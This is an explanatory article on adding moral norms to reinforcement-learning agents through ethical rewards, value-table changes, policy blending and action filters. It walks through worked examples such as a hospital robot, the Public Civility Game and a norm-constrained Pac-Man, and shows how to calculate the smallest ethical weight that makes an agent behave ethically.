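# Moral norms in a learning agent's evaluation of its own actions: separating self-interest from norm compliance

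## What is a learning agent's self-interest, and where can morality enter?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers in future. That number normally measures only how well the agent does the task its designer set. In recent years, researchers in machine ethics, the study of how machines can behave ethically towards people and other machines, have used this method and added a second assessment of the same actions. The second assessment may come from moral norms (rules that oblige, forbid or permit an action in given circumstances), from the welfare of others, or from an outside judge. When the two assessments disagree, the designer must decide which prevails or how much each counts.

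### How the agent scores an action

Suppose a hospital robot carries medicine from a loading dock to a ward and can take one of two routes. The short route is a single corridor where patients stand waiting, and the robot can get through only by pushing them aside. The long route runs through two empty corridors. The robot cannot turn around inside a corridor. Each place the robot can be is a *state*, and each move it can make there is an *action*. After each move, the robot receives a *reward*, a number it tries to accumulate over time. The reward is 10 for arriving at the ward and 0 for anything else, so pushing patients aside does not affect it.

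Later rewards count for less. The designer picks a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1 and multiplies each reward by γ once for every move before the one that earns it. The short route takes two moves, so with γ = 0.9 it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the dock. The long route takes three moves and is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. These are the values of the robot's two possible actions at the dock. The value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts as well as possible afterwards. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation, and an optimal policy accumulates the most reward. In this hospital, the optimal policy takes the robot through the patients.

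The robot does not start out with these values. In Q-learning, a standard method, it keeps a table with an entry for every action in every state, and after each move it corrects the entry for that move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward for the move, s′ is the robot's new state, and the term with "max" is the highest value in the table for any action a′ available there. The bracket is the gap between what the move turned out to be worth and its current value in the table. The learning rate, α, sets the fraction of that gap that each update closes. Suppose that all entries start at 0 and α is 0.5. On the first trip past the patients, the entry for the final move rises to 5. The entry for the first move stays at 0, because the table still held only zeros for the corridor when the robot entered it. On the second trip the first entry rises to 0.5 ×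 0.9 × 5 = 2.25 and the final one to 7.5, and after many trips they approach 9 and 10. Over repeated trips, a reward at the end of a task raises the values of the decisions that led to it, and a moral penalty would lower them in the same way. The robot must also sometimes try the route that looks worse, to find out what it is worth. Where a task has too many states for a table, as chess does, a neural network estimates the values instead.

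The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. This matters for ethics because a robot can learn to keep a promise it made this morning only if its state includes the promise.

### The agent's own reward

The designer chose the robot's goal, but textbooks often present such a goal as the agent's own and describe the agent as maximising its own reward, as Knoks and Slavkovik note in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026). Metanormative theory is the branch of philosophy that asks what moral, prudential and other standards have in common. Knoks and Slavkovik take the textbook wording at face value, for the sake of illustration, because it supplies a standard by which actions can be better or worse for the agent. Some philosophers will object that an artificial agent has no interests,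 but the convention can supply this standard even if their objection goes unanswered. "Self-interest" here means the *individual reward*, which is the reward for the agent's own task, scored without moral considerations.

The *prudential domain* is the standard of what is best for the agent. On Knoks and Slavkovik's reading, a move is good for the agent if its reward is positive, bad if the reward is negative, and neutral otherwise. What the agent prudentially ought to do depends instead on the optimal policy, so it may be right for the robot to lose a point on the best route rather than take an immediate gain that leads away from it.

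The *moral domain* judges the same actions by whether they are morally right or good. Knoks and Slavkovik describe it as similar in structure to prudence but independent of it, so an agent sometimes ought prudentially to do what it morally ought not to do. In the hospital example, the robot prudentially ought to take the short corridor, which is worth 0.9 more to it, but morally ought to go round. Because the two domains are independent, they conclude that the most natural way to represent morality in such a system is a distinct reward function. This *ethical reward* scores actions by a moral code, and the most moral policy is the one that accumulates the most of it.

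That still leaves open what the robot ought to do, all things considered. Philosophers dispute whether there is a standpoint covering every domain, from which one could weigh prudence against morality and reach an overall verdict. Engineers who combine the two rewards have to settle the matter in practice, because a weighted sum or any other rule sets a trade-off or a ranking between them, and the agent will act on it.

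A single number also represents moral reasons poorly. Knoks and Slavkovik use the case of someone who can either keep a dinner promise to a friend or save a drowning child. Saving the child is right overall, but the promise is still a reason against it, which explains why the rescuer feels the need to apologise to the friend. If a designer scored the rescue at 100 and the broken promise at −1, the learner would receive only the total, 99, which does not show that a promise was broken. The same problem arises within prudence, since smoking a cigarette is pleasant but harmful. Multi-objective reinforcement learning eases the problem by keeping several rewards separate in a list, though each is still only a quantity.

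A separate ethical reward function does not guarantee sound morals either. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss an early paper by Abel and colleagues with a toy dilemma called "Cake or Death", in which an agent does not know whether the ethical course is to bake people a cake or to kill them, and can ask a companion first. The function gives a reward of 1 for baking in one state and 3 for killing three people in the other. The example may be a joke, or the second state may only represent a possibility the agent cannot rule out. Taken literally, it makes killing the morally best action in that state. An ethical reward defines "right" and "wrong" inside the system, but whether the code behind it is really moral is a question for moral argument.

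### Four places for a moral code

The most obvious place for morality to enter is the reward. If the hospital robot loses 5 points for pushing patients aside, the short route is worth 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 4.5 at the dock, and the long one, still worth 8.1, becomes optimal. Because the penalty is included in the learned values, the robot turns away before it comes near a patient. But the robot now weighs the penalty against the delivery reward. If a delivery earned 100 points instead of 10, the short route would be worth 85.5 and the long one 81, so the robot would push patients aside again.

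A designer can instead leave the individual reward alone and intervene in the learned values. The robot might keep two tables, one for each reward. At the dock, the ethical table would show −4.5 for the short route and 0 for the long one, while the task table would show 9 and 8.1. The robot could rank its actions by adding the two values, and the task table would still show how much task reward a choice gives up. It could also take the morally best action and use the task table only to break ties. In larger tasks the two tables can be misleading, because the values in each are calculated as if the agent will afterwards act only for that table's reward.

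A moral code can also affect the choice of policy. The agent has one policy for its task and another that reflects the norms, and some procedure selects or blends them. The second policy often comes from people. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program infers a reward function that would explain a demonstrator's behaviour. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) combines a policy drawn from human behaviour with the agent's own. It argues against relying on inverse learning alone because demonstrations of people pursuing the agent's particular goal are expensive to collect and are likely to come from only a few people, whose habits are then treated as ethical. The quality of the result depends on whose behaviour the designer copied.

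The last option is a filter, which checks each action before the agent carries it out and removes the forbidden ones. No reward, however large, can make a forbidden action available. The filter's effect depends heavily on when the designer adds it. If the designer adds it after training, the robot's table still gives the short route a value of 9, so the robot drives up to the patients and stays there, unable to advance or turn round. If the filter is in place during training, the short corridor is a dead end worth 0, and the robot learns to go round. A filter also suits prohibitions better than duties, because to make the robot help a patient who has fallen, it would have to remove every other action.

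### From written rules to learned behaviour

These options are fairly new to machine ethics. The field held its first symposium in 2005, and logic-based methods dominated its early years, as Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan recount in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*. With these methods, the programmer states a moral code in a formal language, and the program derives from it which actions are permissible. This is usually called "top-down", as opposed to "bottom-up" systems, which learn ethical behaviour from data. Some early systems combined the two. GenEth, for example, learned explicit rules for choices in medical care from the judgements of ethicists. *Learning Machine Morality* (2023) recommends such combinations for reinforcement learning. Its three case studies are rewards built on moral frameworks, systems driven by stated principles, and learning under safety constraints.

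Knoks and Slavkovik reconstruct the reasoning behind the turn to reinforcement learning roughly as follows. Moral good and evil are further goals that a user can specify, and a reward function can express any such goal, so standard techniques should be able to produce a moral agent. They call this reasoning sensible but very general, which explains why the proposals differ so widely and why it is often unclear what would make the resulting behaviour moral. A program that reasons from rules can cite the rule it followed, but Knoks and Slavkovik write that agents trained on human feedback, now a common approach, can offer no real justification for a decision beyond having maximised the reward.

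### What the experiments compare

*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) is a systematic review of the work since then. Vishwanath et al. searched databases such as Scopus, IEEE Xplore and the ACM Digital Library for publications that pair "reinforcement learning" with labels such as "machine ethics", "robot ethics" or "value alignment". The search produced 605 results, from which they discarded those that did not deal with both subjects. They report 62 remaining papers in one place and 48 in another. The search misses safety research that uses none of these labels, and they accept that no review of so scattered a field is likely to be exhaustive.

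Researchers modify the reward far more often than any other component. The July 2024 version of the review sorts works by the component they modify: 22 alter the reward function, 8 the policy, 3 the value function, 2 the objective that a neural network optimises, and 4 something else. Four works appear under two headings, so there are 35 in all, and a little under two thirds of them change the reward. Many of the papers treat ethics as one more reward beside profit or efficiency. Others treat it as a constraint, where ethical conduct earns no reward and a breach may bring a penalty, and a further group equates it with the benefit of a whole community of agents. Most do not state which ethical position they implement. The reviewers had to assign one themselves, and counted a paper as consequentialist if it did not explicitly mention rules or norms, so their tally of moral theories is uncertain.

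The same text reports, without giving counts, that very few experimental settings recur across research teams and that the comparison is generally with an agent that has no ethics at all. One exception is a "vegan" version of the video game Pac-Man, used by two teams, in which eating the ghosts counts as unethical. The "public civility game" is more typical. In it, an agent finds rubbish in its way and must learn to take it to a bin instead of throwing it at other agents. Four papers use this game, all from one team. The only type of example that has seen much use is the fair sharing of resources among several agents. Many other experiments use a grid with forbidden squares, and Vishwanath and colleagues found it hard to see what made these ethical problems rather than ordinary exercises in safe learning.

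The experiments usually compare against an agent without ethics, which limits what they can establish. If the hospital robot with a penalty pushes fewer patients than the robot without one, the penalty works, but we can't tell whether a filter or a second table would have done better, because nobody ran them in the same hospital. Shared tests could close this gap, and a few exist, including a set of text adventure games with moral annotations and a simulation of energy distribution in smart grids. As far as Dennis and colleagues are aware, only the team that built each test uses it. This is weaker corroboration than it looks, because Dennis and Slavkovik also co-wrote the review. Dennis and colleagues also complain that machine ethics has dwelt on dilemmas that divide even philosophers, while people who might deploy a household robot mostly want to know whether it will drop its task to stop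 a child from falling down the stairs.

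## How is a moral code turned into a reward?

An ethical reward is a number for each action in each state, whereas moral codes come as rules, ideals and examples. To turn one into the other, some designers write the code down and attach numbers to it, and others have a program infer the numbers from how people behave. Researchers developed the methods described here between 2017 and 2022 in small simulated worlds, and some have since extended the first method to several moral values at once.

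### Norms and praise

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, start from a point in moral philosophy. Older ethical theories sorted actions into three groups: obligatory because they are good, forbidden because they are bad, and permitted because they are neither. Around 1960 philosophers began to discuss acts that fit none of these, such as charity, which is good but which nobody has to perform. The technical term is "supererogatory", meaning beyond duty. A list of duties and prohibitions has no place for such acts, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define a moral value, such as civility, as a pair:

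v = ⟨N, E⟩

N is a finite set of norms, each covering one action. E gives actions a praise score from −1 (strongly damages the value) to 1 (strongly promotes it). N and E must be consistent, so a forbidden act must score below 0 and an obligatory one at least 0. The norms also must not contradict each other. The definition leaves out genuine moral dilemmas. The stated reason is that when good arguments exist for every option, a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would.

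The conversion into rewards treats the two parts separately. Each norm produces a penalty of −1 whenever the agent breaks it, either by doing what the norm forbids or by doing something else when the obligatory action is available. Adding up the penalties for all the norms gives the normative reward, R_N. The evaluative reward, R_E, is the praise score if that score is positive and 0 if it is not. An act that is blameworthy but permitted therefore costs nothing, because the designers did not want to restrict the agent beyond its duties. The ethical reward is the sum:

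R_v(s, a) = R_N(s, a) + R_E(s, a)

Every breach therefore carries the same penalty. If a code forbids both littering and killing, each has a penalty of 1, and one act counts as worse than another only if it breaks more norms.

### The Public Civility Game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate the definition with the Public Civility Game, the task with the rubbish and the bin. Two agents walk from home to work each day, and rubbish blocks the path of the left agent, which is the learner. Carrying the rubbish to the bin takes longer than throwing it out of the way, but throwing it hurts the other agent only if that agent is standing where it lands. The other agent does not learn. It walks towards its own destination but has a 50% chance of standing still at the start, so its position varies between rounds.

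The code for civility contains a single norm, which forbids hitting the other agent with rubbish. Binning the rubbish has a praise score of 1 and hitting the agent has a score of −1. The learner then receives these rewards, which it keeps as two separate numbers for the time being:

| What the learner does | Individual reward | Ethical reward |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives at its destination | 20 | 0 |
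| Throws the rubbish and hits the other agent | −1 | −1 |
| Throws the rubbish aside and hits nobody | −1 | 0 |
| Puts the rubbish in the bin | −1 | 1 |
| Makes any other move | −1 | 0 |

The −1 in the middle column is a deduction for time. If the ethical reward consisted only of the penalty, throwing the rubbish aside with nobody in the way and binning it would both score 0. Since binning takes extra moves, the learner would leave the rubbish on the ground and would still have met all its obligations. The designer could make binning obligatory, but that would be a stricter moral code than the game is supposed to represent. The praise score rewards binning without making it a duty. Whether one point of praise makes up for the lost time depends on the ethical weight, the factor by which the designer multiplies the ethical reward before adding it to the individual reward.

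For a learner that maximises its total reward, however, forgoing a reward of 1 has the same effect as incurring a penalty of 1. The definition of ethical behaviour goes further, requiring an agent to obey every norm and also act in the most praiseworthy way possible. In the game, the agent must therefore bin the rubbish, which would be optional for a person. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues concede that the definition may look too restrictive, but defend it as necessary for a mathematical guarantee.

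### When praise cancels a broken duty

When penalties are added to praise, praise can cancel the penalty for breaking an obligation. Suppose a hospital robot is obliged to answer a patient's call, which has a praise score of 0, but could instead comfort a distressed visitor, which scores 1. Answering the call earns 0 + 0 = 0. Comforting the visitor breaks the obligation and earns −1 + 1 = 0. The ethical reward is the same for both, so the robot has no moral reason to prefer its duty. If two visitors needed comforting, neglecting the patient could earn a higher reward than answering the call.

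A forbidden act cannot cancel its own penalty in this way, because its praise score must be negative. But it can still make later praise possible. A robot that steals money and then gives it to a charity receives a penalty of 1 for the theft and a reward of up to 1, slightly discounted, for the gift. A second gift would make its total reward positive.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if at least one policy obeys all the norms and also earns the most praise that any policy can earn. Under that assumption, every policy that accumulates the most ethical reward does both. Call the most praise that any policy can earn P. A policy that earns P and obeys all the norms has no penalties, so its total is P. A policy that breaks a norm has some penalty and earns at most P in praise, so its total is lower and it cannot be optimal. In the hospital with one visitor, P is 1,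 and the robot can earn it only by ignoring the patient, which breaks a norm. The theorem does not apply there because no policy meets its assumption.

The paper compares this assumption to the principle that "ought implies can", but the assumption is stronger because it requires not only that an agent be able to do its duty, but also that the most praiseworthy course of action never involve a breach. This holds in the Public Civility Game because there is one piece of rubbish and binning it harms nobody. It fails when duties and good deeds compete for the same time or resources, which is common in care work. Discounting makes the assumption even harder to satisfy. If the robot can answer the call first and comfort the visitor afterwards, the delay reduces the praise to 0.9 (with γ = 0.9), while ignoring the call still brings the full 1. The sum correctly favours answering the call first,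 by 0.9 to 0, but the theorem no longer guarantees this result.

Where the assumption fails, the sum lets one fully praiseworthy act offset one breach. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues justify the equal treatment by citing philosophers who hold that a full moral judgement needs both dimensions. That is a reason to include both, but it doesn't establish how much of one makes up for a lack of the other. They also describe the norms as the minimum that an agent must meet before it can live among people, which suggests that norms should come first. A designer could put them first by setting the penalty for a breach higher than all the praise an agent could collect, or by comparing policies on their penalties and using praise only to break ties.

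Later work deals with several moral values. *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir, 2025) proposes using multi-objective learning both to design protocols that fit an organisation's values and to train its members to respect them, including where the values conflict. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) gives each value its own reward function. Knoks and Slavkovik describe the values as ranked in a fixed order. The agent maximises the reward for the highest value first, then the reward for each lower value as far as the higher ones allow, so praise under a lower value cannot make up for a breach of a higher one.

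Knoks and Slavkovik consider this much closer to how philosophers understand morality, but they have two objections. First, the order is the same in every situation, whereas most philosophers think the relative importance of a promise and someone's welfare, for example, depends on the case. Second, the order includes the agent's own task, as the "value of achievement". It can rank anywhere but first, and whenever it ranks above a moral value, the agent will sometimes put its task before morality.

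### Ethics shaping

All of this requires the designer to list the actions that matter. A robot that shops in a supermarket might come across a lost child, a wet floor or an elderly customer who cannot reach a shelf, and nobody can foresee every such case. In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin proposed a method that does not need such a list. They assume that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are doing. Recordings of people walking, jogging or wandering about would then contain the ethical code, so nobody would have to write it down.

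The method turns the recordings into a human policy, which gives the probability that a person would take each action in a given state. It then compares this policy with the agent's current one. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is 0 when they are identical. The agent's reward for an action changes as follows:

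- If the agent is more likely than people to take the action, and people almost never take it, the agent loses c_n × D.
- If the agent is less likely than people to take the action, and people nearly always take it, the agent gains c_p × D.
- In all other cases the reward stays as it was.

The designer chooses the two multipliers, c_n and c_p, and the thresholds for "almost never" and "nearly always". Suppose a robot can step over a sleeping baby or go round it. People step over it 2% of the time, and the robot currently does so 90% of the time. D is then about 3.2, and the robot loses 3.2 × c_n for stepping over the baby. Once it does so only 5% of the time, D falls to about 0.016 and the penalty almost disappears. The penalty therefore shrinks as the robot's behaviour gets closer to people's, whereas a written norm applies the same penalty to every breach.

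Wu and Lin tested this in three simulations. In one, a robot crosses a room of ten squares by ten to fetch milk from the far corner. It receives 20 for getting the milk and −1 for every other move. The room also contains 16 babies, five of them crying, who don't affect this reward. The shortest trip takes 18 moves, and 48,620 routes are that short, so the robot has many ways to be considerate without losing time. With ethics shaping, it walked over fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones, and it took about as long to learn the task as it did without shaping. It also comforted more babies than the simulated people had, because with reinforcement learning it planned a whole route, while they only reacted to babies next to them.

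The other two simulations involve a car in traffic. In one, the car should avoid injured cats lying in the road. The shaped agent hit far fewer of them, with no significant change in collisions or reward. In the other, the car should pick up elderly people with dementia who have wandered into traffic. The shaped agent rescued many more of them, with slightly lower reward and a similar number of collisions.

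Wu and Lin generated the "human" behaviour with a program instead of recording people. The program moved at random but followed ethical rules they had written. In the milk task it obeyed each rule with a probability of 95%, and in the task with the cats it put avoiding cats ahead of avoiding collisions with other cars. The results show that the method can transfer rules from recorded behaviour to an agent with a different goal, but the experiments do not test the method's assumption that ordinary behaviour contains the right rules.

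### Pac-Man with two policies

Ethics shaping produces a single policy, so an observer cannot tell whether the agent made a given move for its task or because of the ethical correction. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) instead uses two policies and an orchestrator that chooses between them at every step. It uses the video game Pac-Man, where the player gains 10 points for each of 97 dots and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 500 for being caught by a ghost and 1 for each step. Two capsules in the maze make the ghosts vulnerable for a short time, during which eating one is worth 200 points. The norm is not to eat ghosts, and the agent has to learn it from examples.

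The examples came from a program that Noothigattu and colleagues had trained with a penalty of 1,000 for each ghost eaten. To imitate human error, they made it choose a random action 3% of the time. From 100 of these games, inverse reinforcement learning inferred how much the player seemed to care about four things:

| Event | Points in the game | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | 10 | 0.003 |
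| Winning | 500 | 0.055 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | −0.971 |
| Losing | −500 | −0.234 |

An agent trained on the inferred weights ate an average of 0.03 ghosts per game and scored an average of 1,269 points, out of a possible 1,370 without eating ghosts. An agent trained on the ordinary points averaged 1,676 out of a possible 2,170.

The orchestrator learns to choose between the two policies based on the distance to the nearest vulnerable ghost. For each choice it receives a weighted sum of the two rewards, including the value of the position the choice leads to. The user sets the weight λ on the inferred reward, and the game's points get the remaining 1 − λ. Noothigattu and colleagues trained an orchestrator for 100 games at each of many values of λ and found an abrupt change in behavior. The agent ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or below and almost none when it was above 0.22. At moderate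 values of λ, it learned to play for points while no ghost was vulnerable, when it could not break the norm anyway, and to switch to the constrained policy after eating a capsule.

A user can see which policy is in control at any moment, which is an advantage over ethics shaping. But the researchers again wrote the norm themselves, as a penalty of 1,000. They also chose the features from which the learner could build a reward, and "ghosts eaten" was one of only four. In a less artificial setting, someone would have to know in advance which features might be morally relevant, and learning from examples was largely meant to avoid this.

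### Norms from a few demonstrations

Neural networks can infer a reward without such a list. In *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Peschl (2021) used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to tell the demonstrations from the agent's behaviour while the agent learns to make the two indistinguishable. The network supplies the inferred reward. In a simulated burning warehouse, the agent's task was to spend its time on a particular square, for instance to operate a fire extinguisher, while lost workers who needed rescuing wandered about. In ten human demonstrations, someone went to the workers and neglected the square. With a weight of 0.1 on the inferred reward and 0.9 on the task, the agent learned both to rescue the workers and to spend time on the square. Peschl presents these results as preliminary.

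*MORAL* (Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning; Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to demonstrators who disagree. It infers a separate reward function from each demonstrator. It then learns how to weigh these functions, and the task reward if there is one, from a judge who compares pairs of the agent's attempts and says which is better. It picks the pairs for which the judge's answer will rule out as many candidate weightings as possible. The judge's answers therefore determine the weights, whereas in the Pac-Man experiment the designer had to set λ by hand.

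In a test similar to the warehouse, with six people to rescue in 75 steps, MORAL asked 25 questions, then saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 steps at the extinguisher. A method that learned a single reward from 1,000 such questions saved almost as many people, 5.62, but spent only about 12 steps at the extinguisher. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not quite even, because MORAL also had 50 demonstrations and the task reward. The demonstrations and the judge's answers were again computer-generated.

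In a larger test, an agent delivered packages in a world that contained people in need of help, dirty tiles and fragile vases. One demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned tiles, but both avoided the vases. When the judge then preferred whichever attempt broke more vases, the agent still broke fewer as training went on, because no weighting of the two inferred rewards favours breaking them. This protection depends on every reward in the mixture being safe. The delivery reward did not depend on whether vases broke, and when Peschl and colleagues added it to the mixture, agents that gave more priority to deliveries broke more vases.

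### Habits and norms

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, criticise the idea that inverse reinforcement learning could guarantee ethical machines. They argue that ethical judgement involves more than a model of behaviour can capture, including how norms apply over time and what would have happened otherwise. They call for a hybrid system that also represents norms explicitly, so that people and machines can reason about them together. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues make a related point: learning from what people do may align a machine with human habits without making it ethical. They consider this especially serious when a norm allows no exceptions, such as the norm that a robot sent to buy an object must never steal it.

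Wu and Lin reply to the charge that inverse learning picks up people's biases. They argue that their recordings come from people pursuing many different goals, so the quirks of any one group should average out and leave the code that nearly everyone follows. But faults that most people share would remain. If almost every driver exceeds the speed limit on a certain road, speeding passes the "nearly always" threshold and the agent earns a bonus for it. The agent could also be penalized for being more willing than people are to go beyond duty, such as by running into a burning house to save a stranger. The written route gave such acts a praise score because few people do them. MORAL has a similar weakness, since the mechanism that protected the vases would presumably also protect a bad habit that all the demonstrators shared.

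They also reply to the objection about time, but less successfully. Their method can keep a running count of recent behaviour in each state, so that the human policy changes when people's norms change. But the objection, as they report it, was about norms that depend on what the agent has already done, such as keeping a promise. Inverse learning cannot infer these norms unless the state records the relevant history, which a count of other people's behaviour does not include. Logic-based systems that check norms explicitly are one way to provide that record.

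The criticism has less force against Noothigattu and colleagues and against Peschl, whose demonstrations are meant to show good conduct rather than simply record what people usually do. Someone still has to decide who is fit to demonstrate, just as someone has to write the norms in the other approach. But a reward inside a neural network is much harder to inspect and dispute than a written norm.

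### Task scores mixed with moral ones

The other criticism, from Knoks and Slavkovik, is that the weights inferred in the Pac-Man experiment do not represent morality alone. They include small rewards for dots and winning, and a considerable penalty for losing, about a quarter as large as the penalty for eating a ghost, even though losing at Pac-Man is not immoral. The demonstrator was trying both to play well and to avoid eating ghosts, and the inferred reward mixes the two aims. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that the system has no moral reward function, and therefore no principled basis for calling any of its actions or policies morally right or wrong.

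Noothigattu and colleagues call their second policy "constrained", not "ethical", and they intend the method for business rules and regulations as well as moral values. If all that matters is that Pac-Man leaves the ghosts alone, 0.03 ghosts per game is a good result. But the mixture matters when someone has to set λ, because raising it gives more weight both to sparing the ghosts and to the values the inferred reward assigns to winning and losing. λ therefore doesn't measure how much of the task the agent gives up for the norm.

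Subtracting the game's known points from the inferred weights would not solve this, because inverse learning does not recover the original values reliably. As a check, Noothigattu and colleagues ran it on games by the agent that played only for points. The inferred weights made eating a ghost worth about twice as much as winning, although the game gives 200 points for eating a ghost and 500 for winning. They accepted the result because it leads to nearly the same play. That is good enough for imitating a player, but the inferred weights are poor evidence of what the player valued.

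Peschl's demonstrations handle this problem better. The demonstrators ignored the agent's task and only rescued people, so the inferred reward could reflect little task behaviour, and the task kept its own reward function. But this approach requires demonstrations of the norm by itself, which is feasible for rescuing workers but less so for a norm about how to do the task, such as driving considerately. Separate demonstrations may also not be enough. Peschl and colleagues found that agents did worse when trained from scratch on the inferred rewards, and took this as a sign that the rewards were still entangled with the situations the original imitator tended to visit.

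## How large must the ethical reward be to outweigh the agent's own?

In the Pac-Man experiment, Noothigattu and colleagues located the weight at which the agent stopped eating ghosts by training it at many different values. A designer who has a written moral code and a complete model of the task can calculate the weight instead. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues show how to do this for their ethical reward, R_v. With R₀ for the individual reward and w for the ethical weight, the sum is:

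R(s, a) = R₀(s, a) + w R_v(s, a)

The agent then learns from this one number with any standard method, such as Q-learning. Combining several rewards into one number is called scalarisation. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call their version *ethical embedding* because it builds the moral code into the environment where the agent learns.

### The smallest sufficient weight

The agent should be ethical and, within that limit, as good at its task as possible. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call a policy ethical if it breaks no norm and earns the most praise available, and *ethical-optimal* if it also accumulates the most individual reward of any ethical policy. In the Public Civility Game, an ethical-optimal agent puts the rubbish in the bin and otherwise gets to work as fast as possible.

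The embedding problem is to find the smallest w above which every policy optimal for the agent is also ethical-optimal. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest because they want to change the original task as little as possible. In later work they also assume the designer has to pay for the incentives.

In an earlier workshop paper, *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar prove that if at least one ethical policy exists, so does a sufficient weight w on the ethical reward. If an unethical policy earns G more individual reward than the ethical-optimal policy, it must also earn less ethical reward, by some amount L. The ethical-optimal policy then has the higher weighted total when w × L exceeds G, or equivalently when w is larger than G/L. A finite task has a finite number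 of policies that pick one action in each state, so one of these unethical policies has the highest G/L, and any w above that ratio gives the ethical-optimal policy a higher total than all of them.

The proof fails if the agent can choose from a continuous range of actions. Suppose a car can drive at any speed s from 0 to 1. Its individual reward is s, and its ethical reward is −s² because faster driving endangers people. The only fully ethical speed is 0. But when the ethical weight w is above 0.5, the weighted sum s − ws² is highest at s = 1/(2w), so a larger weight slows the car but never stops it.

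### The convex hull

Even a small task, with 20 states and four actions in each, has over a trillion policies, so checking them all would take too long. Most are not optimal for any weight. The *convex hull* is the set of policies that are optimal for at least one positive weight. If each policy is plotted with its individual value on the horizontal axis and its ethical value on the vertical axis, these policies lie on the upper-right part of the outer edge.

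The algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute the convex hull. The standard method, Convex Hull Value Iteration, resembles the ordinary calculation of an action's value, but it keeps a set of value pairs for each action instead of a single number.
2. Find the policy on the hull with the highest ethical value, which is the ethical-optimal one, and the runner-up.
3. Solve for the weight at which the ethical-optimal policy overtakes the runner-up.

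The designer only needs to compare the most ethical policy with the runner-up. As the ethical weight rises from zero, the policies on the hull become optimal one after another, in increasing order of ethical value, so the runner-up is optimal just before the most ethical policy is. If the task can start in several states, the designer makes this comparison for each state and uses the largest weight.

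### The Public Civility Game solved

In the Public Civility Game, the hull contains three policies. Under the unethical policy, the agent throws the rubbish out of the way regardless of the other agent. Under the rule-abiding policy, which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call "regimented", it never hits the other agent but does not always use the bin. Under the ethical policy, it always uses the bin.

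| Policy | Individual value | Ethical value | Optimal when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −0.5 | below 5.2 |
| Rule-abiding | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

These values are discounted totals with γ = 0.7, and they can be reconstructed from the rewards. The learner loses 1 point on each move until the one that reaches its destination, which earns 20. If it arrives on its fourth move, the total is −1 − 0.7 − 0.49 + 0.343 × 20 = 4.67, the value of the unethical policy. If it arrives on its sixth, the total is 0.59, the value of the ethical policy, so being ethical apparently takes two extra moves. One point of praise on the fifth move is worth 0.7⁴ = 0.24 at the start. The −0.5 corresponds to a 50% chance of hitting the other agent on the first move. The values of the rule-abiding policy fit an agent that arrives on its fifth move half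 the time, without using the bin, and otherwise behaves like the ethical one.

The rule-abiding policy overtakes the unethical one when

4.67 − 0.5w = 1.43 + 0.12w, so w = 3.24 / 0.62 ≈ 5.2

and the ethical policy overtakes the rule-abiding one when

1.43 + 0.12w = 0.59 + 0.24w, so w = 0.84 / 0.12 = 7

The two policies tie when the weight is exactly 7, so the weight must be slightly higher, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues choose 7.1. The ethical policy is then worth 2.29 to the agent and the rule-abiding one 2.28. This margin is so small that a learner with slightly wrong estimates could settle on the rule-abiding policy, so in practice a designer would want a larger weight than the minimum.

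Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues then trained an agent with Q-learning for 5,000 iterations, with a learning rate of 0.8 and occasional random moves. Its values settled at those of the ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 rounds. They had expected this because they had already proved that the optimal policy is ethical, and Q-learning finds the optimal policy in a task this small if it trains for long enough. The run confirms that the calculation was right, but it doesn't test whether the moral code is good.

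The guarantee also applies only to the agent's final policy. While it is learning, the agent discovers the penalty by throwing rubbish at the other agent, which would be unacceptable with real people. The first two steps also identify the ethical-optimal policy before the designer knows the weight, so a designer who controls the agent could install that policy directly. The weight is more useful to someone who sets the rewards in an environment but does not control how the agents in it learn.

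### Why a weight does not carry over to another task

Suppose arriving at work earns 200 points instead of 20 and every other move loses 10 instead of 1. The moral situation is the same, but the three individual values are now 46.7, 14.3 and 5.9, and the switches come at weights of about 52 and 70. An agent with the old weight of 7.1 would throw the rubbish at its neighbour. The hospital robot had the same problem when a delivery earned 100 points instead of 10.

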